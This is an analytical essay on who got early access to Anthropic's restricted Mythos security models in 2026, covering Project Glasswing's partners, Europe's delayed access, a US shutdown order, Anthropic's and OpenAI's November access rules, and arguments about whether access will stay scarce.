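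Suppose a hospital has paid a contractor to write its appointment system. Nobody else runs that code, so no partner has a reason to scan it, and a flaw stays there until somebody with a good enough model looks for it. The hospital may also have more to lose than a partner. It can't undo the harm from a delayed operation the way a bank can refund stolen money.

Most organisations run both shared programs and their own code. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank and a hospital each have 20 serious flaws, 16 in shared programs and four in their own code, and that a search with the model leads to repairs for half the flaws in whatever code it covers. Glasswing's partners get eight of the shared flaws fixed. The bank, which has access, also fixes two of its own and has ten left. The hospital, which doesn't, has 12 left, so it gets four-fifths of the bank's benefit without using the model. But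 if the hospital is short of technicians and installs only half the patches, it has 16 left. The staff shortage then accounts for four extra flaws, and the lack of access for two.

Early use by a few can therefore protect many, provided that the flaws are in shared software and people install the fixes. Even then, partners can protect themselves before a patch is available. A partner bank that finds a flaw in a shared program can switch off the affected feature until the patch is ready. An outsider usually learns of the flaw when the patch comes out, at the same time as attackers.

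### Who was on the lists

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. One is a bank, and none is a hospital, a utility, a university or a government. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organizations in the first group, but RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* reports that the first fifty included some US government agencies. The unnamed organizations may also have included a hospital, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that the first group did not represent healthcare, power or water well.

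The June expansion brought in those industries and, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026), Samsung and NATO. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, so Anthropic was mostly extending the shared-software approach to more industries. But the 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic thought would need such tools.

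| Group | April 2026 | June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large American technology companies | Nine of the eleven named partners | Still included |
| Hospitals and utilities | None named | Some healthcare, power and water organisations joined, unnamed |
| Open-source maintainers | Linux Foundation a partner, others could apply separately | A stated priority for further expansion |
| Small firms | None named | Security teams could apply from October |
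| Governments outside the US | British government testers | NATO reportedly joined in June, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access by September |
| Independent researchers | None named | Qualifying security professionals could apply from October |

Many open-source maintainers receive more reports of flaws than they can handle. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of bug reports written by AI. By November they had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. More scanning would add to the backlog. But Anthropic reported in June that many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, so maintainers without access may receive the model's bug reports without the tool that could help them respond.

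Organizations given access also need a way to pay for the computing. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost about $20,000, which JPMorganChase can easily afford but most volunteer projects can't unless Anthropic's credits cover it.

### Europe's wait

European officials objected within two weeks of the April announcement. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves. Becker (2026) reported for Reuters that Theurer urged the EU to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access.

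The banks sounded calmer. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank and heads the German banking association, said the banks were well prepared and there was no cause for panic, according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026). His association set up a working group to advise smaller banks in particular. The association has an interest in reassuring customers, and the supervisor in asking for more protection. Neither published evidence of how exposed the banks were.

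The Next Web reports that European finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and infrastructure depend on. No European institution could see the findings. As in the earlier example, these institutions could expect to receive the patches, but without early warning of the flaws.

Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU one of its models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A second supplier makes the EU less dependent on the first, but both were American, so the offer did not reduce Europe's dependence on Washington. The European Commission warned that it would get access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August.

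Around 1 June, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A US order on 12 June then led Anthropic to disable its models for everyone. The Next Web (2026) reports that European governments, companies and research institutions lost access without notice, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The outlet counts ENISA among those cut off, but ENISA probably did not have access yet. The Commission said on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

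Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, three months after the offer, but without the newer version 5.1. The American order explains only part of that delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying that the two sides still had to agree on how to make access secure at the European end. By the time ENISA had the model, the weights of GLM-5.3 were already public or about to be, so it got little of the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide.

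### The rules of November 2026

Two sets of rules that took effect in November cover ordinary products as well as the most dangerous models. Anthropic's rules received more attention than they deserved. Russian media reported on 11 November that the company would start excluding employees of Russian firms, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) checked the list of supported countries and found the November version identical to May's. The policy update that took effect on 12 November mostly clarified existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

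In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to copy Claude. An Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

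According to Meduza, the rules on who may use Claude depend on where people are, whom they work for and who owns the company. Citizenship is not one of the criteria. A Russian who lives in a supported country and works for a local firm may use Claude, but a neighbour employed by a Moscow company may not.

Enforcement appears inconsistent. Anthropic began checking identities in April and may ask for a government document and a selfie. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic had published no totals by 12 November, so outsiders can't tell how many eligible people it has shut out by mistake.

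Since 20 November, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models, such as a router that sends each request to one of several models, has needed OpenAI's approval. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services have to match OpenAI's safeguards and investigate suspected misuse.

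Some resellers in the Chinese market use pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). Customers who lose such a service would pay between three and twenty times as much to buy directly from OpenAI, if it accepts them. One affected reseller, b.ai, has over two million users and lets them log in and pay anonymously, which would make it hard to meet a duty to investigate misuse. Huxiu expects b.ai to change its business or give up OpenAI's models.

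However, cheap resellers did not always deliver what they advertised. Huxiu cites an audit in which resold models scored up to 47% lower than the official ones, and almost 46% of tests could not confirm that the model was the one advertised. British officials also saw attackers using resold access in autumn. OpenAI therefore has a real safety reason for the rule as well as a commercial one, but the resellers' honest customers bear much of the burden.

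### Leicht's case that access will stay scarce

In *Cut Off*, an essay written after the release of Mythos Preview, Leicht argues that AI will not become abundant enough for everyone to buy what they need, contrary to what some policymakers outside the United States expect. The essay describes three limits that reinforce one another.

For security, developers will hold back models that help attackers and check customers more strictly to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. If a rival can copy a model within six months, the original developer has only six months to earn back what it spent on research.

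The second limit is computing power. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served another customer. A developer short of chips gains less from a new foreign customer, and must weigh that gain against the cost of complying with another country's laws. American firms might even get priority over the supply. Leicht points to the GAIN Act, an earlier proposal in Washington that would have given Americans the right of first refusal on American chips.

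The third is the US government. Leicht expects that once officials control access for security reasons, they will use it as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

Leicht accepts that Mythos-level ability may be very cheap within a year, but argues that Mythos's successor will not be, because the best models have become more expensive over time. Last year's ability at a low price does not help a company much if its competitors or attackers have the best model.

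Events since then support parts of this argument. The US government took control of some access, and its refusal to exempt Britain showed how little influence an ally had. But the refusal does not show that officials wanted anything in return, so the prediction about leverage is still unconfirmed. Events have so far given less support to the argument about computing power. Anthropic was short of chips in April but still put Fable 5 on general sale in June. A shortage can also raise prices for everyone without excluding particular customers, although higher prices still favour rich ones.

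How much falling prices help those without access to the best models depends on whether they face an opponent and how capable that opponent is. The attackers British officials described in autumn used cheap open models, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all their attacks. A hospital facing them doesn't need the best model, though a central bank facing a foreign intelligence service might. For tasks without an opponent, such as translating patient leaflets, a cheap model that does the job is enough, even if others have better ones.

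Leicht suggests that allied countries offer American companies favourable terms for building data centres, such as subsidised energy, in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would lose power to its data centre. The guarantee could not override an order like the one in June, but Leicht expects companies with money at stake abroad to lobby against such orders.

### Whether excluded countries turn to China

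The Stimson Center warns that countries that fear losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. It adds that poorer countries already favour open models and that Chinese ones are spreading widely there, but it gives no adoption figures. Even good figures would not show whether the restrictions caused the adoption, since a ministry might have chosen a Chinese model because it was free, even if Anthropic had never restricted anything. It would be more informative to compare countries that lost access in June with similar ones that had never relied on American models.

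Allied governments showed little sign of such a switch in 2026. Britain asked for an exemption, the Commission stepped up its talks with Anthropic, and ENISA took Mythos 5 when it could get it. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, a French developer, which would reduce dependence on America without increasing dependence on China. But these are rich allies reacting over a few months, and governments with less hope of getting onto a list may choose differently. People and companies in Russia and China have already had to look elsewhere, because Anthropic's rules leave them no lawful way to use Claude.

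### What anyone has measured

The claims about unequal access rest mostly on argument rather than data. The published figures on patching do not compare organisations that have access with similar ones that don't, and Anthropic has not said how many flaws its partners fixed. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with a public model. This suggests a browser maker limited to the public model was missing many flaws. But Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox and may have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

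Mythos 5.1 designed working proteins far more often than is typical in the field, so it is plausible that research laboratories without it fell behind, but no count of discoveries or publications shows that they did. Nagel's concern about "competitive distortions" is also reasonable but unquantified. There is a figure for the revenue that Anthropic expected to lose from Chinese-owned companies, but it measures what they would have spent on Claude. They could spend the same money on a rival, so their actual loss might be much smaller.

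Anthropic could make better evidence possible by publishing its membership lists, which it has not done. It admitted organisations in April, June and October, so a researcher with the lists could compare how quickly the June and October groups repaired their software that summer, before the October group had access. The comparison would also need records from before April, because critical organisations were admitted first and the groups differ in other ways too.

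### How long the gap lasts

How long outsiders wait depends on what they need a model for, and security and biology professionals wait longest. Defenders of restriction can correctly say that the wait is short for ordinary programming. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, nine weeks after the April announcement, though the June order then interrupted access for 18 days. People outside the vetted programmes waited about five months before Anthropic let Fable search their code for flaws. They still can't use it to write exploits, which security testers need to do to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

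Short gaps can also recur. If a developer produces a new model every four months and the public waits two months for each, the public is a generation behind half the time. A programmer without early access works a little more slowly during the wait than a competitor who has it. The wait may do a hospital no harm unless attackers have a comparable model, in which case one successful attack can cause more harm than years of slower programming. Anthropic's pause of 30 November could make the next wait longer than two months.
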